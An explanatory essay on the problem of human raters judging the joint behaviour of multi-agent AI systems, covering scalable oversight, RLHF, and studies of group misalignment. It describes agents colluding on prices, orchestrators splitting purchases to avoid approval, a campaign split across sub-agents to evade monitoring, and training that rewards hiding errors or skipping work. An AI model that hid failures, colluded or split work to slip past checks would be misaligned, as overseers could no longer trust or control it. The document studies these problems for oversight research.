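# How human raters can judge the joint behaviour of many AI agents

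## The task of judging agents that work together

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge what those systems do. Raters read a model's answer or follow part of its work and give a verdict, which developers use to test or train the model. This practice began with one model giving one answer. Developers now also assign many AI agents to one task, and raters then have to judge how all the agents' actions fit together. There is often too much for one person to read, and sometimes too much to understand.

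An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using ordinary software such as a web browser or a company's ordering system as its tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent by this definition. Each agent's run leaves a transcript, a record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs.

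A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, each of which can affect what the others do or know. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a design in which a lead agent breaks up a user's question, starts three to five sub-agents that search at the same time, and compiles an answer from what they find. Sub-agents may see very little of the whole task. In the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in which agents put mathematics into a form that a computer can check, a sub-agent has no access to the orchestrator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files it receives.

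Joint behaviour is what all the agents did together, including the order and effect of their interactions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) uses the trajectories of all the agents (their sequences of observations and actions) plus the messages between them as the unit of evaluation. Agents can also influence each other through shared files, so a rater who reads only the messages can miss how a false belief spreads. Reid and colleagues describe a case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one agent there invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked a second agent to look up the list, and the second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching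 for the list, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

### Two orders for laptops

Suppose a company requires human approval for any purchase above $10,000. Agents A and B each order $6,000 of laptops, and Agent C pays both bills. All three are sub-agents of one orchestrator, and no human approved anything. Did the agents break the rule?

Only the orchestrator's instructions show whether the agents broke the rule, because the laptops, prices and payments can be exactly the same either way. If the orchestrator had a single request, to equip a new sales team, and gave half of it to A and half to B, then the company made one purchase of $12,000, which a person should have approved. If the sales team and the warehouse had each asked for laptops for unrelated reasons, then the company made two purchases of $6,000, and the agents kept the rule.

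A $12,000 purchase went through without approval, whether or not the orchestrator was cheating. It might have split the order to get under the limit, or simply because splitting up work is its job.

### Why one person cannot observe everything

Four obstacles make it hard for a rater to judge the joint behaviour of a group of agents. It is useful to distinguish them because a solution to one may not help with the others.

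The most obvious problem is volume. According to Transluce, a research lab that builds software for analysing transcripts, a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand one incident of July 2026. Agents also work faster than people read. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who have to keep up come to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task, and how they approve by reflex after enough approval requests. Still, more raters or more hours can reduce the problem of volume.

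The whole record of the laptop case might fill only a few pages, but they are split across several transcripts, so more hours would not help much. A's order is in A's transcript, B's is in B's, the payments are in C's, and the reason for all of it is in the orchestrator's. Reid and colleagues count this scattering among the main risk factors of multi-agent systems. Inside one company, someone can in principle collect the transcripts. If the laptop supplier runs its own sales agent, that agent's transcript belongs to another firm, and the rater may never get to see it.

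After collecting the records, raters still have to work out which events led to which, because agents act at the same time. Reading line by line works well enough for a lone agent's transcript. But *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that events in a group of agents form what computer scientists call a partial order. In some pairs of events, one could have influenced the other, while in other pairs neither could have. Suppose agent A placed an order at 10:02 and agent B placed one at 10:03. A rater who reads the two in that sequence may assume that B knew about the first order and added to it. The clock times alone can't establish this, so the rater has to check whether anything (a message, a shared file, a changed account balance) reached B from A in that minute.

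A rater may have every record, correctly connected, and unlimited time, but still lack the expertise to know whether the work was good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental limit, unlike the mistakes people make when they are tired or rushed. Even in the laptop example, the rater has to know what counts as one purchase under the company's rule, which is a question for whoever wrote the purchasing policy. A group of agents can make the problem worse because their work may span several fields. If one agent writes software, another drafts the contract and another does the accounts, a rater who can check the code probably can't check the contract.

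### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and the phrase has shifted in meaning since Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so trainers use quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can pass that check by sweeping the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues saw this largely as a problem of limited time. People can judge the work properly, but only a small fraction of it, so training has to make the most of that fraction.

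By 2022 the emphasis had moved from time to ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term now covers both concerns and also refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call the same research "amplified oversight" because it aims to use AI to amplify what a human rater can do.

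Both definitions fit a single AI system best. The 2016 definition is about the volume of work to judge, and the 2022 definition is mostly about the expertise needed to judge it. Scattered records and simultaneous action hardly come up in either, because a single agent leaves one transcript, in order. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did discuss sub-agents, but as a way to make oversight easier. If a top-level agent delegates its work and rewards its own sub-agents, people need to judge only the top-level agent's few large actions. A footnote notes that the sub-agents may then do things that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals. Ten years later, scalable oversight for groups of agents is still at the proposal stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not carry over to large populations of them,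 and lists scalable oversight for multi-agent settings among the work the foundation would like to fund.

### Three jobs a rater may have

What a rater needs to see depends on what the rating is for.

Scoring the result means checking the state of things after the agents have finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight. The result is whether a reservation exists in the database. By this standard, both versions of the laptop story get full marks, because the laptops arrived and the company paid for each of them once.

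Judging the conduct means asking whether the agents acted acceptably, for instance by keeping to the rules and staying within their authority. This verdict can differ from the verdict on the result. Anthropic's engineers report that their model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution. A rater scoring the result for the customer would approve, but a rater judging the conduct would want to know whether the airline meant to allow the loophole.

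Anthropic's engineers, in their account of the research system, recommend asking whether the agents reached the right outcome by a reasonable process, since two runs can take different and equally valid paths. But for agents that change files or databases, they had success judging the final state instead of every turn. That is sensible where only the final state matters, but it would fail in the laptop example, because the final state is the same whether or not the agents broke the rule.

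A rater may also give feedback for training, in which case the verdict changes the model. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, distinguish evaluative feedback, where a person watches an agent and reacts to its decisions as they happen, from preferences, where the person watches two behaviours and picks the better one. A rater can base either kind on the result, the conduct, or a mixture of both, and training will push the model towards whatever the rater rewarded.

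### How preferences train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns preferences into a training signal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later used it to train chatbots. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the method as a cycle of three steps:

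1. Compare. A person sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. In the 2017 experiments these were video clips of one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds over the average pair.
2. Fit a reward model. A separate model learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each stretch of behaviour a score.
3. Train. The agent practises and changes its behaviour so as to earn high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies the next round of comparisons.

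The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write $R(\tau)$ for the total score that the reward model gives to a trajectory $\tau$. The chance that a rater prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ is then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% with a lead of 1, and about 95% with a lead of 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap in points to predict how often one player beats the other.

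Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.31 if the model gave 73% to the trajectory the rater chose, and 1.31 if it gave 27%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

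Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The reward model replaces the rater for all other interactions, so it also spreads the rater's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that preferences are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts the same trade-off for much more capable systems. Human oversight of every action would cost too much, so a cheaper AI judge does most of it, even though that judge will be less accurate and typically weaker than the AI it oversees.

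In the 2017 experiments, the rater saw all the behaviour behind each comparison, which was one agent acting for a second or two. With a group of agents, somebody has to decide what the trajectory $\tau$ contains. It could be only A's order, or it could include the orchestrator's instructions, both orders and both payments. A rater will need much longer than five seconds to compare two trajectories of the second kind.

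## Why rating each agent separately misses joint faults

Suppose the company with the $10,000 limit hires three raters to check the laptop order. One rater scores Agent A's transcript, another scores B's, and the third scores C's. A rule then combines the three scores into a verdict on the whole purchase. The rule could be an average, a veto for any rater who objects, or a neural network trained on thousands of earlier cases. The choice of rule makes no difference, because the three scores don't contain the information needed to judge the whole purchase.

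### Identical views, different verdicts

In one version of the story, the split purchase, a single request is divided between A and B, which breaks the rule. The other version, the separate purchases, involves two unrelated requests and keeps the rule. Suppose that A, B and C receive identical instructions in both versions.

1. Each agent's transcript is then the same in the split purchase as in the separate purchases.
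2. Each rater has the same evidence both times, and so gives the same score.
3. The combining rule receives the same three scores both times, and so returns the same verdict.
4. The right verdicts differ, so the rule gets one of the two purchases wrong.

Nothing in the argument depends on laptops. Call the part of the joint behaviour that one rater sees that rater's local view. Write $v_i(\tau)$ for rater $i$'s local view of the joint behaviour $\tau$, $s_i$ for the way rater $i$ turns a view into a score, and $F$ for the combining rule. If $v_i(\tau) = v_i(\tau')$ for every rater $i$, then

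$$F\big(s_1(v_1(\tau)), \dots, s_n(v_n(\tau))\big) = F\big(s_1(v_1(\tau')), \dots, s_n(v_n(\tau'))\big)$$

Real raters are less consistent than this, and may give the same transcript a 6 in the morning and a 7 in the afternoon. But that variation is unrelated to which purchase took place, so a rule that relied on it would be guessing. If half of all such cases are split purchases, no rule can expect to be right more than half the time. If one in ten is a split purchase, the most accurate rule approves everything, which is right 90% of the time but never catches a breach. Hiring ten raters for each transcript only gives a more precise estimate of a score that is the same whether or not the purchase was split.

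*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives the general version, a theorem from control theory about observers who each see only some of a system's events. A rule that always gives the right verdict exists if and only if no acceptable behaviour looks the same to every observer as an unacceptable one. Adding a fourth rater who reads the orchestrator's transcript would therefore make the right verdict possible in the laptop case.

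The theorem's positive result requires the observers to hand over everything they saw. Suppose the company changes its policy to let each team spend $10,000 a month without approval, and A and B both buy for the sales team. A's $6,000 order is fine if B spent $3,000 and a breach if B spent $6,000. Neither transcript alone shows whether the team exceeded its limit, but anyone with both figures can add them up. If each rater reports only that the order looked fine, nobody can work out the total from their reports. Tripakis and Rudie use a similar example, in which one observer counts one kind of event, another counts a second kind, and the behaviour is good only if the counts are equal.

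It is also hard to know in advance whether simple verdicts will be enough. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) considered two observers who each send a single yes or no, where the final verdict depends on whether their answers differ. Yin proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether the observers have a way of answering that always produces the right verdict. An algorithm does exist for more familiar rules, such as "reject if anyone objects". The impossibility result concerns systems that can run for any length of time. For a short task with a limited number of possible runs, someone could in principle check them all.

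### Always match, always clash

In the laptop case, the raters lacked a document. Separate ratings can also fail when the raters, between them, see every single action.

Two robots are carrying a long table towards a pillar. If both pass on the left or both pass on the right, the table gets through, and otherwise it hits the pillar. Each robot goes left half the time, in no particular order. One rater watches robot A, another watches robot B, and neither learns whether the table got through. Compare three teams:

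| Team | Both left | A left, B right | A right, B left | Both right | A goes left | B goes left | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always clash | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Each tosses its own coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Robot A's rater sees the same thing with every team, and so does robot B's, so they can't tell the perfect team from the useless one even after a thousand runs. A person who watches both robots can tell the teams apart in one run.

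Scores don't help either. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the scores that A's rater gives for going left and right, and let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the same for B. Over many runs, the average total is $(a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R)/2$ for all three teams, whatever the four scores are. A company that picked the team with the highest ratings would be choosing at random, and training on those ratings would not reward the robots for matching.

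Unlike in the laptop case, checking the result would rescue the raters here, since a table either gets past a pillar or doesn't.

### When separate ratings are enough

In much of what groups of agents do, the value of one agent's work depends little on what the others do. If ten agents each answer a different customer's email, the team's work is worth roughly the sum of the ten replies. Improving one reply improves the total, and ten raters can each rate one agent's work without talking to each other.

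No such sum exists for the robots. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the scores would have to satisfy $a_L + b_L = 1$ and $a_R + b_R = 1$, so the four scores would total 2. They would also have to satisfy $a_L + b_R = 0$ and $a_R + b_L = 0$, so the same four scores would total 0, which is a contradiction.

Raters don't need the team's value to be a strict sum of the agents' own values. *QMIX* (2018), which describes a method for training teams of agents, allows any combination in which the team's value never falls when one agent's own value rises. According to the paper, this approach fails when an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment, as it does for the robots.

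Separate ratings can also work if every interaction is visible to a rater, for instance because one rater watches both robots. How many agents one rater must see together depends on the task. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict a team's reward by adding up scores for single agents, pairs or triples. In one game, six agents had to divide themselves evenly between two actions. Scores for three separate pairs were not enough, but scores for all 15 possible pairs ranked the team's choices almost perfectly. Pairs work in this game because a more even split has more pairs whose members chose differently. A 3–3 split has nine such pairs, a 4–2 split has eight, a 5–1 split has five, and a unanimous team has none.

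In another game, the team won only if exactly one of the six agents sent a telegram. Every method tested, including scoring all groups of three agents, overrated the outcome where no agent sends one. A single agent usually does better by not sending a telegram, because another agent may send it. Companies have many jobs like this, such as paying a bill, which exactly one agent should do.

Tripakis and Rudie offer a condition that a company could check before hiring raters: for every possible behaviour, at least one rater can tell whether it was acceptable. Each rater then answers "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "can't tell", and the company follows whoever is sure. No algorithm can settle in general whether some way of combining the raters' answers would work, but one can check this condition if someone describes the system and what counts as acceptable precisely enough. Few companies could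 write such a description for agents that produce free text.

Agents can produce a joint fault without interacting. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows this with lending agents at a bank. Suppose two applicants are equally creditworthy, with a true score of 700, but the second has a short credit history. An agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, say 10 points for the first applicant and 40 for the second, and lends to anyone above 680. The first gets a loan and the second doesn't. A local check tests whether applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision, and every agent passes it every time. Yet the bank turns down far more people with short histories, and may break a limit on how unequal its approval rates can be. Detecting this fault takes less work than watching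 agents together, because a tally of even one agent's approvals would reveal the gap.

### Evidence from groups of agents

The argument proves that separate ratings can fail. How often they do fail depends on how real models behave in groups.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how groups of agents settle on opinions. They gave a group of 50 copies of one model two opinions to choose between. At each step, their program picked an agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose one. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats versus dogs.

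When agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the group always came to support self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started out supporting biological sex classification, the group ended up supporting it in almost all of the 25 runs. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups using the same model came to support renewable energy from every starting point.

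Two numbers explain the difference. Let $m$ be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m + h)\big)\right]$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and $h$ measures its own leaning. Take $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. In an evenly divided group, the agent picks its favoured opinion 69% of the time. If 94% of the group is on the other side, it does so only 6% of the time, so the 94% majority keeps renewing itself. With $\beta = 2$, a group can get stuck like this whenever the leaning is weaker than about 0.27.

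By this measure, groups could get stuck on the opposite of their default opinion for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with the Gemini model in the study and about 30% with the ChatGPT model. De Marzo and colleagues use the word "misalignment" in the title in a narrow sense. They count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, so a group of models that prefer dogs is misaligned if it settles on cats. A rater who tests one copy on its own sees the default opinion, but the group may settle on the opposite.

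Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports higher-stakes experiments with a pricing game, in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and a rater could find that agreement in any one transcript. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Each transcript would then show a seller checking public prices and matching them, which honest shops also do, so a rater would have to see how all the prices moved together to suspect collusion. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs went this way or how far prices rose, so the experiment is better evidence that silent price-matching can happen than that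 it is common.

In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. A careful rater might well object to one such program, but whether the queue collapsed depended on how many other agents had written one too. Anthropic attributes this to agents being "low variance", meaning that copies of a model in the same situation tend to do the same thing. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop", a name that causes a problem only when more than one agent picks it.

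### Teams with one conscience-stricken member

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between agents and teams in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, the agents worked as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client. One client, a bank, wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and had noticed how much it earned from poorer households and minority customers who refinanced or paid late. The other two tasks were software projects. In one, the agents built a news recommender from a collection in which false stories attracted more views.

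With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader used the principles Anthropic publishes for its models to score the ethics of the consultants' proposals from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of that gap came from single agents refusing the job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters then scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The AI grader gave 0.42 and 0.85, so the human raters saw a somewhat smaller gap.

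The transcripts suggest why rating the agents one by one would have missed the team's fault. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering the ethics of the plan. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, and the proposal still went to the client. Raters who read one transcript at a time would see competent arithmetic from the financial agent and exemplary conduct from an objector.

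Still, the human raters in this study easily saw the fault because they read the finished proposal. The study is evidence against rating agents separately, and it suggests that people can spot joint faults when they see the team's product.

The gap also depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale for the consultants, and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the other software project, a treatment policy for sepsis patients. For the news recommender, it stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini, showed no consistent gap. Teams of better models may therefore behave as well as their members on some tasks but not on others, and nobody yet knows how to predict which.

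### Are these faults real, and could one agent reveal them?

One reasonable objection is that these results come from simulations. Agents that pick opinions from a list, with no memory and nothing to lose, are very unlike a purchasing department. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that De Marzo et al. and Shen et al. mean different things by alignment, and that neither study shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. So the experiments don't establish that aligned agents form misaligned groups.

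At least one real case closely fits the identical-views argument. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to Claude sub-agents. Anthropic, which disclosed the campaign in November 2025, had monitoring in place, but it failed when the harm was spread across the agents. The campaign worked like the split purchase, and here the orchestrator really was cheating. The case shows that separate checks can fail outside the laboratory when someone sets out to defeat them, but it is weak evidence of how often honest groups go wrong by accident.

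Another objection is that some joint faults can be predicted from one agent's habits, so raters could catch them without watching the group. The best evidence for this comes from De Marzo and colleagues, who found $\beta$ and $h$ from the way an agent responds to different majorities, then started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly identified the opinion pairs on which groups stayed stuck and those on which they recovered. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) similarly finds that a group's consensus follows from the bias of a single model and the strength of the interaction.

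Other studies seem to find the opposite. In *MAEBE* (2025), Erisken, Gothard and colleagues asked small models 90 moral questions, first alone and then in groups of six that talked for four rounds. For most models, the answers given alone did not reliably predict the group's answers, which tended to be more extreme. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), some populations of 24 agents agreed on the word their members had initially disfavoured. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports biased groups whose members had seemed unbiased alone.

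The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things about a single agent. Erisken and colleagues recorded what a model answers before any other agent has spoken. De Marzo and colleagues recorded how its answer changes in response to the others. That response is also a habit of one agent, and a tester can measure it with little effort by inventing the other agents. A test with an invented crowd at the job queue would probably have exposed the 30 requests a second. Reid and colleagues recommend a more laborious test that assembles all the agents as the company will deploy them and lets them interact over many rounds, since these failures take time to build up. This also catches interactions that no tester thought to invent.

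A company can use either kind of test to learn what its agents are likely to do, but neither test shows what they did on a particular day. Even if the company knew that its orchestrator often splits large orders, a rater would still need the orchestrator's transcript to judge this case.

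## What training rewards when raters see only part of the work

If raters miss a fault in the agents' joint behaviour, it can do more damage in training than in testing, because the agents may learn to do things that only looked good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding it and approved.

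Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general effects of training on ratings from people who see only part of the work in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their analysis covers one agent and one rater, so it needs some extension to apply to a team.

### From a partial view to a reward

Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in a run, and $v(\tau)$ the part that the rater sees. Let $G(\tau)$ be the real value of the run, meaning the score the rater would give after seeing and understanding all of it. The rater can't calculate $G(\tau)$ from $v(\tau)$, so they form a belief about what happened. Write $B(\tau' \mid v(\tau))$ for the probability they give to each possible run $\tau'$ after seeing $v(\tau)$. Their score is the average value under that belief:

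$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid v(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

When the rater compares two runs, the Bradley–Terry formula applies to these scores instead of the real values. Ordinary RLHF ignores this and treats each preference as a judgement of the whole run, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that doesn't affect training.

An agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions. The average real value of the runs it produces is $J(\pi)$, and their average rated value is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. The company wants the policy with the highest $J$, but training optimizes $J_{\text{obs}}$.

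### A failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software. It first earns 1 point by installing the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. Hiding a failure this way loses 1 more point, because the user would rather know.

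The rater sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only the driver installation, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 and hiding the error subtracts another 1, so a hidden failure is worth $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$. The rater gives that log the average of the two values, $-2$. A visible failure gets $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding the error therefore makes the run 1 point worse but raises its score by 2.

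| Policy | Real average, $J$ | Rated average, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours a policy that hides errors, even if the agent has no plan to fool anyone. If the agent sometimes discards error messages by chance, those runs score better when the installation fails, so training makes discarding them more common.

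A more suspicious rater would solve the problem here. Hiding errors no longer raises the agent's score once the rater thinks a silent log has more than a 5 in 6 chance of concealing a failure. But suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure gives an honest stop $-4.4$ points. Trying the installation with errors visible is worth $-2.5$ on average, and the rater scores it correctly, so training reinforces trying. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because otherwise the rater would suspect it of having tried and hidden the failure. No other level of suspicion fixes this case, because a hidden attempt either leaves the same log as stopping or shows a success, so it always looks at least as good as stopping.

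### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far a rater is wrong in each direction:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\ G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ is the underestimation error. In the table's example, the rater scores a hidden failure at $-2$ when it is worth $-5$, so $E^+ = 3$. $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the averages of these errors over the runs of a policy $\pi$. Half the installations fail, so the error-hiding policy has $\bar E^+ = 1.5$.

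A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its rated value are both higher. An agent can do this by hiding errors or by skipping work. In a second task, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy. Installing NumPy correctly is worth 5 points and leaves no message. If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, an agent that skips NumPy appears to have earned 5.5 points when it has earned 1. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, trying it earns 3 points on average but appears to earn 2.75, so training teaches the agent to skip it.

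A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower real value. The attempt at a hopeless CUDA installation is an example. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The advisor ends up better informed, but this is a worse use of the hour because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

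The main theorem shows that these are the only two ways training can go wrong in this model. It assumes that the same events always produce the same view, that the rater compares runs by their expected value as above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If this policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the top rating, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to the truly best policy.

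The proof is short. For every run, the rated value minus the real value equals $E^+ - E^-$, since at least one of the two errors is zero. Averaging over runs gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher rated value and a lower real value than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, so the trained policy has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

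In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express the same result as an inequality in which the rating error has to grow by at least as much as the real value falls. In the table, hiding errors lowers the real value by 0.5 and increases the rating error by 1.5. The theorem doesn't limit the loss of real value, which could be tiny or disastrous.

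Real training doesn't reach the optimum that the theorem assumes, but there is evidence that it moves towards it. Lang and Forré cite work in which models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers and computer programs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares earlier and later stages of training in OpenAI's o3 line of models, using tasks that tempt a model to deceive. In one task, the model has to falsify a regulatory report or face negative consequences. Changing the model's beliefs about the oversight made little difference to its behaviour early in training but a large difference later. This fits the idea that training teaches models to satisfy the grader, although it doesn't show that the grader's partial view was the cause.

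### Would a rater who knew the agent be misled?

If the rater in the example knew that the agent always hides its errors, they would read a silent log as a failure and give it $-5$, and training would no longer reward hiding. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly, knows how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. Such a rater will still misjudge single runs, but the mistakes cancel out on average. The rater could even work out the agent's average score without looking at any runs.

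A rater could know the policy exactly only if they already knew how often the agent hides its failures, and raters are there partly to find out things like that. Their knowledge would also go out of date, because training keeps changing the policy. Suppose a rater knows that today's agent always tries to install CUDA with errors visible. This agent never leaves a silent log, so the rater hasn't learned what one means. If tomorrow's version leaves one and the rater assumes that the agent stopped early, the hidden failure gets 1 point, whereas a visible one gets $-4$.

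Being right on average is also not enough for judging conduct. A rater who knows that an orchestrator splits one order in ten to avoid approval could mark every order down a little. Over a hundred orders the total penalty would be right, but nobody could tell from the scores which ten broke the rule.

Raters who see only part of the work can't always steer training to the best behaviour, even if they choose their answers strategically. Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent has three options, A, B and C, and no set of answers leads training to C, the best one. The rater can't tell the usual results of B and C apart, but can recognise A's result, which C occasionally produces. If the rater prefers the usual results of B and C, training selects B, because B never produces A's result. If the rater prefers A's result, training selects A.

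### When each rater sees one agent

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values, so what follows applies their analysis to teams and is not something they proved. The theorem's reasoning still carries over easily, because it uses only a rated value and a real value for each run. The rated value can come from one person's belief or from the sum of ten people's scores. If training maximises the combined score and produces a team that is not the best one, then overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down.

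Suppose that human approval takes a day at the company with the $10,000 limit, and that raters prefer prompt orders. An orchestrator has to wait for approval if it gives a $12,000 request to one agent, but not if it splits the request equally between Agents A and B. Each agent's raters then see a prompt order below the limit. These raters can't detect the split, as shown earlier in the argument about identical views. If the company trains the whole team on their scores, it will also reward splitting, because split orders go out sooner.

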